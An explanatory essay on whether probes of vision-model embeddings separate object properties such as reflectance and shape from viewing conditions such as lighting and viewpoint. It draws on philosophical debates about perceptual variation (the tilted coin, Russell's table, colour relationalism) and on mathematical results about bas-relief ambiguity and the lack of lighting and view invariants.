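# Whether interpretability probes separate object properties from viewing conditions in vision models

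## Probes, objects and viewing conditions: the background

A grey card in sunlight and a white card in shade can send the same amount of light to a camera, which then records the same pixel value for both. People can usually still tell the cards apart because they take in the rest of the scene. It is harder to tell whether a computer vision model does something similar, because it computes its answers using millions of internal numbers whose meanings no engineer assigned.

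Interpretability research studies those internal numbers. Its most common tool is the probe, a simple predictor that estimates one property (the greyness of the card, say) from the numbers without changing the model. With probes and related methods, researchers can test whether a vision model separates facts about an object from facts about how it was photographed.

The card case follows from a short equation. For a matte surface, one that scatters light evenly in all directions,

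light received = reflectance × illumination.

Reflectance, also called albedo, is the share of incoming light that a surface sends back. Typical white paint has a reflectance of about 0.85 and typical black paint about 0.05. Illumination is the amount of light that falls on the surface. Give the grey card a reflectance of 0.3 and put it in sunlight of 300 units; give the white card 0.9 and put it in shade of 100 units:

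0.3 × 300 = 90 = 0.9 × 100.

The number 90 fits either card. It also fits a reflectance of 0.45 under 200 units, and any other pair with the same product.

If the two cards lie side by side under one light, the white card reflects three times as much light as the grey one, both in the sun (270 against 90) and in the shade (90 against 30). Because this ratio stays the same when the light changes, a system that compares neighbouring pixels can recover the cards' relative reflectance, which it can't get from a single pixel. The comparison assumes that the same light falls on both cards, so it fails if a shadow edge runs between them.

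The equation omits gloss, light reflected from nearby objects and the camera's processing. It also omits wavelength. Real surfaces reflect different fractions of different wavelengths, so for colour the multiplication has to be done separately at each one. But the equation is enough to define perceptual constancy, a stable response to an object property (here reflectance) while the viewing conditions (here illumination) change.

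### Sorting the variables

Object properties, such as shape, size and reflectance, stay the same when the viewpoint, the light or the observer changes. Viewing conditions are the circumstances in which a camera or an eye views the object, such as camera direction, distance and lighting. The philosopher Schellenberg (2008), in *The Situation-Dependency of Perception*, makes much the same distinction between an object's intrinsic properties and the "situational features" that determine how it is presented. In her example, a blue couch in yellow light could present the same colour as a green couch in standard light.

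On her account, how the couch looks in that light is still a fact about the world. Other things being equal, any observer in the same spot would see the same thing. Perceiver-relative effects instead come from whoever or whatever is perceiving. Byrne and Hilbert discuss a coloured chip that looks pure green to one viewer and yellowish green to another. The chip is the same for both, and the lighting can be too, so the difference must come from the viewers.

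Calling a model a "perceiver" extends the word's usual meaning and implies nothing about experience. The term covers everything between the incoming light and the model's internal numbers that can change while the scene and the camera position stay fixed: the sensor, the exposure, the training and the weights. If the exposure time doubles, for example, a sensor that responds in proportion to light records 180 for both cards instead of 90. The camera's position is therefore classed as a viewing condition, while the way it records light is classed as a perceiver-relative effect.

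Pose is hard to classify as either an object property or a viewing condition because the word can refer to two things. A mug's orientation on the table stays the same when the photographer walks round it, so it seems like an object property. Its orientation towards the camera changes with every step. Green and Schellenberg (2017), in *Spatial perception*, count orientation and distance with respect to the viewer as "perspectival" properties, which are relations to the viewer's location and involve nothing mental. This classification covers the mug's orientation towards the camera but not its orientation on the table. The two can be impossible to tell apart in an image. With a plain background and even light, turning the mug one way gives the same picture as moving the camera round it the other way.

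Colour is also hard to classify as an object property or a viewing condition, because its dependence on illumination is disputed. According to Mizrahi (2022), realists say colours are independent of illumination and relationalists deny this. Mizrahi holds that colours depend on illumination but are still objective, intrinsic properties of surfaces. Reflectance is safer to classify because it is a measurable physical quantity.

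### Inside a vision model

Many of the models that researchers probe are vision transformers. These networks cut an image into square patches, turn each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), and pass the vectors through a stack of layers called blocks, each of which updates them. *RootQuantV2* (2026), for example, estimates the length of plant roots from underground photographs. It divides an input of 896 × 896 pixels into a grid of 56 × 56 patches, or 3,136 in all. Its underlying model has 24 blocks and represents each patch with 1,024 numbers, so each block outputs about 3.2 million numbers per image.

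Training sets a network's weights, which are then the same for every image. Its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular image. An embedding is the vector with which the model represents an image or part of one, such as the 1,024 numbers for a single patch or their average over an object. Different layers represent different information, so a claim about what "the model" represents is usually a claim about one layer. *SegDINO* (2025), a method for outlining objects in medical and everyday images, draws on several blocks to get both low-level structure and high-level meaning.

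Four families of model recur in this research, and they differ mainly in what they learn from. Supervised classifiers learn to predict the categories that people have assigned to images. Self-supervised encoders learn from images alone. MAE (masked autoencoder) learns to fill in hidden patches of an image, while DINOv2 learns to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image. Image-text encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with their captions. Diffusion generators such as Stable Diffusion learn to remove noise from images, and can then turn pure noise into an image, usually to fit a text prompt.

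*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet et al., 2023) uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. The student is trained to match the teacher's output on a different crop of the same image, and also on individual patches that only the teacher receives. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) scaled this approach up to seven billion parameters and compressed the result into smaller models, including the one in the root system above.

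Differences in training signal give some reason to expect differences between model families. Oquab and colleagues argue that captions only approximate what an image contains, so text-guided training may lose fine detail. It seems plausible that the lost detail includes lighting, since few captions mention the position of the light source.

### Training and scoring a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a general tool. The procedure is short. A researcher collects images for which the property is known, often by rendering them, because the rendering program then supplies exact labels. The researcher runs the images through a frozen model, one whose weights stay as they are, and records the embedding **h** at one layer. Then comes the fitting, which looks for weights **w** and a constant b such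 that

prediction = **w** · **h** + b

comes as close as possible to the true value. The prediction is just a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. For categories the probe computes one such sum per category and converts the sums into probabilities. Finally the researcher scores the probe on images that played no part in the fitting.

Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without affecting it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe for the image's category had an error of 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first group of layers and 31% after the last. Layers cannot add information about the picture that the pixels lacked, but they change the form of that information. A linear probe measures whether a weighted sum can extract a property from a layer's output.

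Linear probes may be the wrong test for spatial properties. In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) see no clear reason why a model should encode 3D properties linearly, so their probe for depth and surface orientation is a larger network that reads several layers at once. However, a more flexible probe can compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's features. They keep the models frozen because a good result after fine-tuning could mean either that the model already represented depth or only that its weights were a good starting point for learning it.

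A probe's score depends on how the researcher divides the data. In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) probes eight frozen models for the direction from which a camera views a pair of spheres. Ding uses 33 of the 48 rendered scenes for fitting, 7 for choices such as which layer to use, and 8 for the final test. All views of a scene stay in the same group, because otherwise a probe could do well by recognising the scene. Because 359° and 1° are only 2° apart, the probe predicts the cosine and sine of the angle and converts them back. The score is the average error in degrees, and random guessing gives 90°. For other quantities the usual score is R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

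Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a probe's score depends on the model, the model's training data, the type of probe and the images used to fit it, and that the score means little without baselines. The score also depends on the property being probed. El Banani and colleagues got blurry, inaccurate depth maps from CLIP and detailed ones from DINOv2. In Ding's scenes the two models are nearly level, with errors of 2.7° and 2.6° on familiar camera paths. Because the studies differ in probe, images and target, neither refutes the other, and a ranking of model families from one does not carry over to the other.

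### What "separate" can mean

The claim that a model separates reflectance from lighting has at least four readings, and they call for different tests.

The weakest sense of separation is that probes can read out both variables from the same embedding. An embedding can meet this standard even if it mixes the two variables. For example, logarithms turn the light equation into a sum, log light = log reflectance + log illumination, where the two terms on the right can be written as r and e. If a model's embedding is the pair of numbers (r + e, e), a probe can recover both variables exactly, since the second number is e and the first minus the second is r. But any change in illumination changes both numbers, including the only one that depends on r.

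A readout may also have to keep working when conditions change. A probe fitted only on photographs taken in the shade, where illumination is always 100, can get every training card right by dividing the light received by 100. For the grey card in the sun, it returns 90 / 100 = 0.9, the reflectance of the white card. A probe's coverage is the range of viewing conditions in its training data, and outside that range the probe has to extrapolate.

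In a more geometrical sense, separation means that the two variables lie along different directions. An embedding is a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers, and a change in the scene moves the point. In a factorized embedding such as (r, e), changing the light moves the point along one axis and changing the card moves it along the other. In an entangled embedding such as (r + e, e), changing the card moves the point along the first axis, while changing the light moves it along a diagonal that partly shares that direction. A model could also be invariant to lighting, keeping only r and dropping e. Its encoding of reflectance would then stay the same under any light, but a probe could not recover the lighting.

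The most demanding sense of "separate" concerns how the model uses its representation. A researcher tests this by editing the activations, which is called an intervention, and observing how the model's output changes. If the variables are separate in this sense, editing the representation of the lighting changes the lighting in the output but not the card.

A model may pass one of these tests and fail another. El Banani and colleagues found that depth and surface orientation could be read from single images in several models, especially DINOv2. When they used the same models' features to match points on an object across two photographs, the matches were accurate for small changes of viewpoint and very poor for large ones. Ding's probes had errors of 2° to 7° on the camera paths used for fitting. Outside those paths, seven of the eight models stayed within about 8°, while the error for Stable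 Diffusion 3 rose to 22°. Yet Stable Diffusion 3 had the clearest geometry, measured by how well a single pair of directions, common to all scenes, accounts for the way the embeddings change with the viewing angle. Its R² was 0.87, the highest of the eight. SigLIP had the lowest, at 0.41, but its readout extrapolated well.

In PixArt-α, a text-to-image generator, a probe could also read the viewing direction even though editing it did not control the view. Removing that pair of directions at one block raised the error of a viewing-direction probe at the next block from 7° to 37°, so the information does pass through them. Ding then held the embedding at a new viewing direction while the model generated an image, requesting turns of 90° and 180°, but the view moved by at most 7°. The edit was aimed at a viewing condition, but it changed an object property, the material of the spheres, along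 with the shadows and the texture of the ground. The result comes from one model and eight renders, the half of the original sixteen that the model could reproduce faithfully before any edit.

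## Philosophical arguments from perceptual variation

As with a camera, the light that reaches an eye depends on both the object and the view. Philosophers have long argued over what this implies about human perception. Some concluded that people never directly see objects, only something in their own minds that changes with the view. Few accept that today, but philosophers still disagree about what vision registers besides the object, and their answers suggest different things to look for in a model's embedding.

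### Russell's table

Bertrand Russell begins *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) with an ordinary table. The table is rectangular, but from almost anywhere in the room, two of its corners look sharp and two look blunt. It is the same colour all over, but the parts that reflect the light look much brighter than the rest. When Russell moves, the apparent shape and pattern of colours change. He concludes that he is immediately aware only of "sense-data", such as patches of colour, and infers the table's real shape and colour from them.

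As O'Dea (2018), in *Art and Ambiguity*, points out, the idea was not new. George Berkeley had used similar cases in his *Three Dialogues* (1713): lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a warm one, and the water can't be both. David Hume's version, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), is the easiest to set out in steps:

1. As a person walks away from a table, what the person immediately sees gets smaller.
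2. The table does not get smaller.
3. One thing cannot both get smaller and stay the same size.
4. So what the person immediately sees is not the table.

Step 4 follows from the other three, and almost nobody disputes steps 2 and 3, so critics reject step 1. People can report from experience only that the table *looks* smaller. Inferring step 1 from this requires the principle that whenever something looks small (or bent, or trapezoidal) to a person, the person is aware of something that really is small (or bent, or trapezoidal). Howard Robinson, who defends this principle, calls it the Phenomenal Principle. It is not obvious why anyone should accept it, since a straight stick looks bent in water, and that seems possible even if nothing bent is there.

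Thomas Reid made a more specific reply to Hume in 1785. A table of constant size takes up a smaller angle at the eye as the viewer moves away, so by geometry a real table should look smaller from further away. The apparent shrinking is therefore what one would expect if people do see the real table.

Evidence about vision also counts against Russell's claim that people infer the real shape. O'Dea notes that the visual system compensates for viewpoint and lighting at an early stage of processing, and that even insects behave in ways that show constancy. But these replies only block the conclusion that people don't see tables. Philosophers still have to explain what changes in the experience as the viewer moves.

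### A coin at 60 degrees

A tilted coin reduces the problem to a single number, the ratio of height to width. For the coin itself the ratio is 1. When the coin leans back by an angle θ, a distant observer's view of it keeps its full width but loses height, so that

ratio in the image = ratio of the object × cos θ.

A coin that leans back by 60° projects an outline half as high as it is wide, because the cosine of 60° is 0.5. Most people would still say that it looks round. The outline's height-to-width ratio is the product of the object's own ratio and the cosine of its tilt, so it is ambiguous in the same way as the product of reflectance and illumination. An upright ellipse with a ratio of 0.5 projects the same outline as the coin (0.5 × 1), and so does an ellipse with a ratio of about 0.71 that leans back by 45° (0.71 × 0.71). To tell the three apart, the visual system has to use other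 information, such as shading, the coin's visible rim or the slight difference between the two eyes' images.

People do not always answer "round", though. In 1931 the psychologist Robert Thouless had participants choose an ellipse to match a tilted circle as it appeared from where they were. According to O'Dea, they tended to choose a shape between the circle and its projected outline. For the coin above, that would be a ratio between 0.5 and 1.

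O'Dea also describes a similar effect for colour, which Arend and Reeves found in 1986. Participants adjusted a coloured patch under one light until it matched a patch under another. When asked to make the two look as if they came from the same piece of paper, they compensated well for the difference in light. When asked to match hue and saturation, they came closer to matching the light that reached the eye.

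The same person looking at the same scene can report on the object or on something nearer to the image, depending on the instruction. Green and Schellenberg set three requirements for a theory of this. It should explain both how a coin looks the same from different angles and how it looks different, it should not make the experience contradict itself, and it should not imply that everyone who looks at a tilted coin is under an illusion.

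### What looks elliptical?

Sense-data theorists answer that the viewer is aware of a mental item that really is elliptical. This makes the elliptical look accurate and avoids any contradiction, because the ellipse is in the mind while the roundness belongs to the coin. The theory has trouble meeting the requirement that the coin look the same from every angle. On the usual version, people only judge that the coin is round, whereas it seems to *look* round too. A theorist could fix this by adding a second, round sense-datum. A more serious objection concerns where sense-data are. If they are in physical space, instruments ought to detect them, and if they are somewhere else, it is unclear how anyone becomes aware of them.

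Christopher Peacocke attributes the coin's elliptical look to a sensory quality of the experience rather than to a mental object. On his view, the experience represents the coin as round, and the sensory quality represents nothing, so it can't conflict with the coin's roundness. Green and Schellenberg report the objection that the coin's look from a given place is a fact about the world, like the look of the blue couch in yellow light, and that a purely mental quality leaves this fact out.

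Alva Noë locates the elliptical shape outside the mind. If a pane of glass stood between the viewer and the coin, at right angles to the line of sight, the coin's outline on the glass would have a ratio of 0.5. That ratio is a measurable fact about the coin in relation to a place, and it would be true even if nobody were there. Noë holds that people perceive this projected shape as well as the real one. The two shapes are different properties, so perceiving both involves no contradiction, and the coin has both, so there is no illusion.

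Critics answer that projections are flat, but solid objects don't look flat. They also cite Thouless, whose participants picked ellipses rounder than the projection, though they should have picked matching ones if people perceive the projection accurately. If people misperceive the projection, the theory no longer avoids illusion.

To explain the in-between matches, Christopher Hill proposes that people perceive what he calls Thouless properties. These belong to the object in relation to a viewpoint but change less steeply than the projection does. For example, the coin at 60° might have a Thouless shape with a ratio of 0.7. The theory is attractive because it fits what people report and still treats their experience as accurate.

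A Thouless property is hard to define without referring to the reports. Green and Schellenberg raise a version of this problem for viewpoint-dependent properties in general. An object has many such properties, and a theorist has to specify which one the visual system picks out, given that apparent shape does not change in proportion to the projection. The problem seems especially hard for Hill's proposal, because geometry alone gives the ratio of 0.5, but the 0.7 comes only from observers' behaviour. If another observer's matches gave 0.8, the extra 0.1 would seem to depend on the perceiver, and it would be odd to attribute it to the coin.

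Others explain the appearance without an elliptical property. A. D. Smith says that a tilted penny looks round and tilted away, and that this is all there is to describe. His view fits David Marr's 2½-D sketch, a proposal in vision science that records the distance, direction and orientation of each visible patch of surface. This view loses nothing about the image, since multiplying the true ratio (1) by the cosine of the slant (60°) gives the projected ratio (0.5). It also meets the requirements about contradiction and illusion without any additions.

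But Thouless's participants readily accepted that a tilted circle looks somewhat squashed, which Smith denies. Robert Briscoe suggests that people see the squashed shape only when they adopt a special imaginative attitude. Alternatively, they may misjudge the circle's real shape. There is evidence that objects look more compressed in depth the further away they are, which would make a tilted circle look slightly elliptical. The experience would then be partly an illusion, and whether it is one is an empirical question.

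Schellenberg's own account also holds that experience represents both the coin's intrinsic shape and a viewpoint-dependent property, but the viewer need not be aware of slant or distance as such. The viewpoint-dependent property is whatever the intrinsic shape and the viewer's location jointly determine. Someone looking at a near tree and a far one may be aware only that they are somehow the same size and somehow different. Schellenberg thinks that perceiving slants and distances is too sophisticated to require of every perceiver. This leaves the account vague, because it does not yet specify which of the many jointly determined properties makes the coin look elliptical.

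O'Dea accepts that "round" and "elliptical" contradict each other, and denies that anyone experiences both at once. Normally the coin looks round and tilted. With effort a viewer can switch for a moment to seeing an upright ellipse, as with the two ways of seeing a line drawing of a cube. Whatever the viewer sees must be consistent with the light, so a coin that looks elliptical must also look untilted. In the equation, the ratio changes from 1 to 0.5 and the slant from 60° to 0°, so the product of the ratio and the cosine of the slant stays at 0.5.

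The evidence for this comes from ambiguous pictures. Researchers have drawn series of pictures that change gradually from one clear interpretation to another. Viewers' perception of the middle pictures switches back and forth on its own. At the ends of the series, the switching stops, but viewers can still briefly force the less obvious interpretation. O'Dea thinks a tilted coin is like a picture at the end of the series. That would explain why closing one eye and keeping still make the coin's elliptical look easier to see, since both remove information about depth. It would also explain why philosophers thought the elliptical look was always present, since checking for it makes it appear.

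Thouless's results are also a problem for O'Dea, though a smaller one. If viewers switched completely to an upright ellipse, their matches should be at 0.5. Matches in between would require either a partial switch, to something like the 0.71 ellipse at 45°, or a mix of the two interpretations.

### Burge on constancy

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge asks what makes a sensory state a perception of anything. His answer relies on constancy. Some internal states only register stimulation, varying with the light at the eye and carrying information about it as a light meter does. A system perceives when it can also represent the same feature of the world in the same way across very different patterns of stimulation. Stable responses to a coin's roundness, whatever its slant, indicate that the system is estimating something beyond its own surface.

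By this standard, people perceive the coin's roundness and its slant but only sense the elliptical shape of its image on the retina. *Shape, Perspective, and What Is and Is Not Perceived* (Burge and Burge, 2022) adds that the sensed shape still affects perception. Seeing a coin face-on and seeing it at a slant are different perceptions of the same roundness, often with different speed and accuracy. Constancy in Burge and Burge's sense therefore does not require a viewpoint-invariant representation. They point out that object properties become easier to decode in the higher areas of visual cortex, even though information about viewpoint is still present there.

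Burge and Burge also warn against treating any neural activity that correlates with a property as a perceptual representation of it, and this warning applies equally to probes. Anyone who rejects constancy as the criterion for perception will use a different one, and may count the elliptical shape as perceived. Burge and Burge hold that the criterion comes from the explanations that have worked in vision science, which start from the sensed image and end with estimates of the scene, and not from a choice of definition.

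### The search for the elliptical coin

Most of this argument rested on introspection until Morales, Bax and Firestone (2020), in *Sustained Representation of Perspectival Shape*, tried to settle part of it by experiment. Participants saw an elliptical coin head-on next to a circular one and had to find the ellipse as fast as they could. The circular coin was either also head-on or turned so that its projected outline had the same aspect ratio as the ellipse.

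The reasoning comes from studies of visual search. People take longer to find a red square among red triangles than among blue ones, because the red triangles share a visible feature with the target. Similarly, if a tilted circle looks elliptical in some sense, it should slow the search for an ellipse more than a circle seen face-on does; otherwise, it should be no more distracting.

Participants responded more slowly in all nine experiments. In the first experiment, responses to the tilted circle took 542 milliseconds on average. The slowdown also appeared with squares and trapezoids, when the coins varied in area and width, when participants had to look for a second before answering, and when the coins were real wooden objects on view for nearly half an hour.

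Burge and Burge reanalysed the data and argued that the experiments support no conclusion about perspective. Overall accuracy had been at least 95%, which the original article took as a sign that participants were not confused about the real shapes. Burge and Burge separated the two conditions and found more errors with the tilted circle in every experiment. These are some of their figures for correct answers:

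| Experiment | Circle facing the viewer | Tilted circle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: rendered coins | 98.5% | 94.6% |
| 5: rendered, with dynamic cues to 3D shape | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| 6: rendered, one-second delay before answering | 96.3% | 93.7% |
| 8: real wooden coins | 97.4% | 94.5% |
| 9: real wooden coins, unconstrained viewing | 98.4% | 97.2% |

The figures for the rendered coins exclude participants who scored below 80%. With everyone included, accuracy in the first experiment was 87.1% and 83.5%. Across the experiments, larger slowdowns went with larger losses in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. Burge and Burge interpret this as an ordinary case of a harder task producing slower and less accurate answers.

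Burge and Burge then argue that the design could not show why the task was harder. Turning a coin changes its shading, its highlights and how much of its rim is visible. When the projected outlines match, participants have to rely on these cues, which Burge and Burge consider weaker. The experimenters could not have removed these cues, because without them nobody could tell a tilted circle from an upright ellipse.

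Their last objection is that a perceived "perspectival shape" isn't needed to explain how people see shape, because scientists already use the retinal image to do so. The distance between lens and retina is fixed in humans, so the shape an object projects towards the eye and the shape of its image on the retina always vary together. Until an experiment can vary them separately, Burge and Burge see no reason to add a perceived elliptical shape to the explanation. They suggest that such an experiment might be possible for perspectival size in certain fish, whose lenses move relative to the retina.

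In their reply, *Empirical Evidence for Perspectival Similarity*, Morales and Firestone (2023) say that the accuracy figures support their view. If a tilted circle shares something with an ellipse, people should be slower and less accurate at telling the two apart. The results would have counted against their view only if participants had been slower but more accurate, because that would suggest greater caution. Morales and Firestone seem to be right about this.

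Morales and Firestone similarly reply that shading and the visible rim add differences between the two coins, which should make the ellipse easier to find. The argument that the remaining cues are weaker is harder to answer, as they admit. They appeal to the delayed-response experiment and the real coins. If participants were slow only because they needed time to work out that the tilted coin was round, a second of viewing or half an hour with the same wooden objects should have removed most of the slowdown, and it didn't. That is good evidence against a temporary difficulty in recovering the real shape, but weaker evidence against a lasting one, since participants still made more errors with the tilted circle after the one-second delay.

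The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Morales and Firestone claim that a tilted circle and an upright ellipse share some aspect of their appearance. They leave open what that aspect consists in, and deny that they ever proposed a new entity between the object and the eye. Burge and Burge call this kind of similarity well known, and accept that people are often aware of an elliptical shape when they look at a tilted plate. But they attribute that awareness to sensing, and they don't think the experiments show that the similarity caused the delay. Morales and Firestone's claim is not trivial in philosophy, because Smith and Eric Schwitzgebel deny that a tilted coin looks elliptical in any sense.

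Even if the shared outline did cause the delay, it need not have done so through conscious experience. Henke and Weksler (2024) suggest in *(Un)conscious Perspectival Shape and Attention Guidance in Visual Search* that unconscious representations of the outline could steer attention towards the tilted coin before the participant sees it as anything in particular. The results would then be compatible with both Smith's and O'Dea's descriptions of the experience. Without this explanation, O'Dea has to suppose that participants switched to the elliptical interpretation during a speeded task in which the switch could only hurt their performance. That seems unlikely, since switching usually takes effort.

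Morales and Firestone also propose testing whether people ever attribute the elliptical look of a tilted coin to a nearby object. When people glimpse a red square and a green triangle, they sometimes report a green square, because the visual system has attached a feature to the wrong object. The same error might occasionally occur with the coin's elliptical look if that look is a separate feature, but it should not if the look is only part of how the visual system represents a round, slanted object.

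### Which light is pure green?

In all these cases the viewer or the coin moves, but a colour can look different when only the person looking at it changes. Pure green, or "unique" green, is green with no trace of blue or yellow. In 1968, Hurvich, Jameson and Cohen asked people with normal colour vision to find it in the spectrum, and their choices ranged from about 490 to 520 nanometres. A light of 505 nanometres will look yellowish to someone whose unique green is near 490 and bluish to someone whose unique green is near 520. The observers differ in the pigments of their eyes and in how their visual systems combine the signals.

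The philosopher Jonathan Cohen builds an argument on such cases in *The Red and the Real* (2009). With Byrne and Hilbert's chip, for instance, there seems to be no principled reason to say that one viewer is right and the other wrong, so Cohen argues that it is better to count both as right. But the chip can't be both pure green and yellowish green if these are properties it has on its own. Cohen concludes that colours are relations, a view called colour relationalism. On this view, the chip is pure green for one observer in these circumstances and yellowish green for another.

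Russell argued that people are immediately aware of something other than the table. Cohen, by contrast, holds that his observers see the chip and are right about its colour, and he revises the account of what colours are.

Realists such as Byrne and Hilbert, who identify colours with types of reflectance, reject the step from "nobody can say who is right" to "both are right". They hold that at most one observer sees the chip exactly as it is, and the others are slightly wrong. There can be a fact about who is right even if nobody is able to discover it. This lets realists keep the everyday thought that a tomato has its colour whoever looks at it. They also have a natural account of disagreement, whereas relationalists hold that the two observers are describing different relations and so don't contradict each other.

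Cohen replies that a realist should be able to say what would make one observer's pure green the correct one, even if nobody could check it. Taking the average of observers' judgements doesn't seem to settle this, because the average depends on who happens to be alive. Measuring the chip's reflectance doesn't settle it either, because observers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the chip is pure green. This is probably the strongest argument for relationalism, although it applies much more to fine shades than to broad differences, such as that between the colours of a ripe tomato and a lime, which can be explained without relationalism.

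Mark Kalderon defends a pluralist answer, on which the chip has several colours at once and different observers pick out different ones. Pluralists can say that both observers are right and that colours don't depend on who is looking. But they have to give up the assumption that a surface can't be pure green and yellowish green all over at the same time.

Three positions with similar names are easy to confuse. Colour relationalism is a theory of what colours are. The relational view of perception, also called naive realism, is a theory of experience. It holds that to see a chip is to stand in a direct relation to the chip itself, which is part of what the experience consists of. One can accept either theory without the other. Weksler, in *Retinal images and object files*, uses "relational properties view" for the claim that the elliptical appearance of a tilted coin is a relational property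 of the coin. This is similar to Noë's view about shape and implies nothing about green.

### From accounts of experience to embeddings

These accounts are about human perception, so anything they suggest about an embedding is an inference. If s is the coin's true ratio, θ its slant and p its projected ratio, then p = s × cos θ.

Smith's view suggests looking for the true shape s and the slant θ along separate directions, with no separate representation of the projected shape p. Noë's view suggests that p would be represented as well. A flexible probe cannot distinguish these cases, because it could compute p itself by multiplying s by cos θ. A linear probe is more informative, but even if it recovers p, the rest of the model may not use it. Hill's account suggests looking for a quantity between s and p. If a probe for the true shape erred towards the projection at steep slants, that might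 be evidence of such a quantity, or it might only reflect imperfect shape constancy.

O'Dea's proposal can be tested by intervention. If an embedding holds one consistent interpretation at a time, changing its encoded slant from 60° to 0° while keeping the image the same should also change its encoded shape from 1 to 0.5. In a fully factorized embedding, the same edit would leave the shape at 1. Burge's criterion requires the estimate of s to stay stable over a wide range of slants, including slants outside the probe's training range, whether or not p can also be decoded.

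The sense-data tradition is the hardest to apply to vision models, because nothing in a network corresponds to an inner object of awareness. The closest counterpart may be the order of processing, with the apparent property p available in early layers and the object's actual property s only in later ones.

Researchers who choose labels for a colour probe already take a side in the debate over perceptual variation. If they use reflectance values from a rendering program, they have a fixed standard and can count one of two disagreeing models as wrong. No such standard exists for pure green. If they use one person's colour names, the probe measures agreement with that person, and somebody else would label the same chips differently.

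## What one image and one successful probe can establish

A rendering program supplies the true reflectance of every surface, so a researcher can always check a probe's answer. But the image may not contain enough information to determine that answer. The grey card and the white card show this for a single pixel. Even a whole image, with its edges, shading and shadows, does not determine reflectance without further assumptions.

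### The bas-relief ambiguity

Sculptors have long carved flattened figures that look fully rounded from the front. In *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille (1999) show two marble figures that rise only 5 centimetres from their background. They prove that the same uncertainty about depth affects every matte object if the lamps are far away and the camera sees along parallel lines, as a distant camera with a long lens nearly does.

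Write f(x, y) for the depth of the surface at image position (x, y), and replace it with

new depth = λ f(x, y) + μx + νy.

The positive number λ flattens or stretches the object, while μ and ν tilt it. For every such change in shape, a matching change in reflectance and lighting keeps the image exactly the same.

A single patch of surface shows how the changes cancel. Suppose that part of the light comes from the direction of the camera and part from the left, and that the patch slopes so as to face left. Then

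light received = reflectance × (frontal light + slope × sideways light) / √(1 + slope²).

The flattened object below has 9/16 of the original's depth:

| | Original | Flattened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slope of the patch | 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Reflectance | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Frontal light | 80 | 80 |
| Sideways light | 90 | 160 |
| Light received by the camera | 96 | 96 |

A level patch with a reflectance of 0.8 sends 64 units to the camera in both cases. On a patch that slopes equally steeply the other way, the bracket comes to 80 − 120 for both objects. A negative value means the patch is in shadow, so the shadows match too.

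Taking more photographs from the same place doesn't help if the lamps are unknown, because for each new lamp there is another that would make the flattened object look the same. Moving the camera slightly doesn't help either, because a small turn shifts each point in the image in proportion to the turn multiplied by the point's depth. A shallower object that turns further produces the same shift. In renderings by Belhumeur and colleagues, a flattened head turned by 7° looks almost the same as a normal head turned by 5° and a stretched one turned by 3.5°. A large turn, such as one that brings the profile into view, reveals the difference.

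Outside knowledge can also resolve the ambiguity. Anyone who knew that the object in the table had a single coat of paint could reject the flattened version, which needs a reflectance of 0.6 in one place and 0.8 in another. But the required variation in reflectance is often slight. When Belhumeur and colleagues changed the depth of a head by up to half without changing its reflectance, the difference could not be seen from the front. If a probe recovers the true depth of a head from one frontal photograph, the model has probably learned how deep heads usually are.

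### Functions that ignore the lighting

The bas-relief result compares an object with distorted copies of itself. *In Search of Illumination Invariants* (Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, 2000) proves a more general result. For matte objects under distant point-like lamps, no calculation on an image can give the same value for an object under every light and still give different values for different objects.

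Chen and colleagues show that for any two photographs, say one of a mug and one of a shoe, it is possible to construct a single object that would produce both pictures under two different lamps. A calculation whose result doesn't depend on lighting must therefore give both pictures the same value.

The easiest case has one lamp behind the camera and an equally strong one directly to the side. In the formula above, the side lamp gives reflectance × slope × light / √(1 + slope²), and the frontal lamp gives the same expression without the slope. Dividing the first by the second leaves only the slope, so a pixel with the value 60 in the mug picture and 80 in the shoe picture needs a slope of 0.75. Adding up the slopes along each row of pixels gives the shape, and either picture then gives the reflectance. The finished object is a steadily rising surface with an odd pattern painted on it. It looks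 like a mug under the side lamp and like a shoe under the frontal lamp.

The proof assumes smooth images with no completely black areas, and it ignores light that bounces between parts of the object. With bounced light included, the result still covers every continuous function of the image. It doesn't cover systems that see several photographs of the same object under different lamps, or objects restricted to a single plane. The second exception is why the threefold ratio between the white card and the grey one stays the same when the lamp changes, as long as the cards lie side by side. If one of them could tilt, the ratio would depend on where the lamp was.

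### Functions that ignore the viewpoint

Burns, Weiss and Riseman (1993) show a similar result for viewpoint in *View variation of point-set and line-segment features*. Objects made up of points in space have no general view invariants, however many points they have. This is true for perspective, for parallel lines of sight, and for the common approximation that uses parallel lines but scales the picture with distance.

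The coin tilted by 60° has the same outline as an elliptical disc with an axis ratio of 0.5, seen face-on. Any function of the outline that stays constant across all views of each object must therefore have the same value for both. *Limitations of Non Model-Based Recognition Schemes* (Moses and Ullman, 1992) extends this argument to any two objects by connecting them through a chain of shared outlines.

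When points are viewed along parallel lines, a chain of four objects is enough to link any two ten-point objects, A and B, through matching images. Object C has the horizontal and vertical positions of A's points but uses the horizontal positions of B's points as depths, so it looks exactly like A from the front. Object D has the horizontal and vertical positions of B's points and uses A's horizontal positions as depths, so it looks exactly like B from the front. Viewed from below, C shows A's horizontal positions along one axis and B's along the other. D shows the same positions when viewed from above, and a quarter turn of the camera makes the two images identical. A function of the image that ignores viewpoint must therefore have the same value for all four objects.

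Moses and Ullman show that the function still can't tell objects apart if it is allowed to fail from about 14% of viewing directions, as long as similar objects cause failures from similar directions. Considering only objects close to some typical shape doesn't help either.

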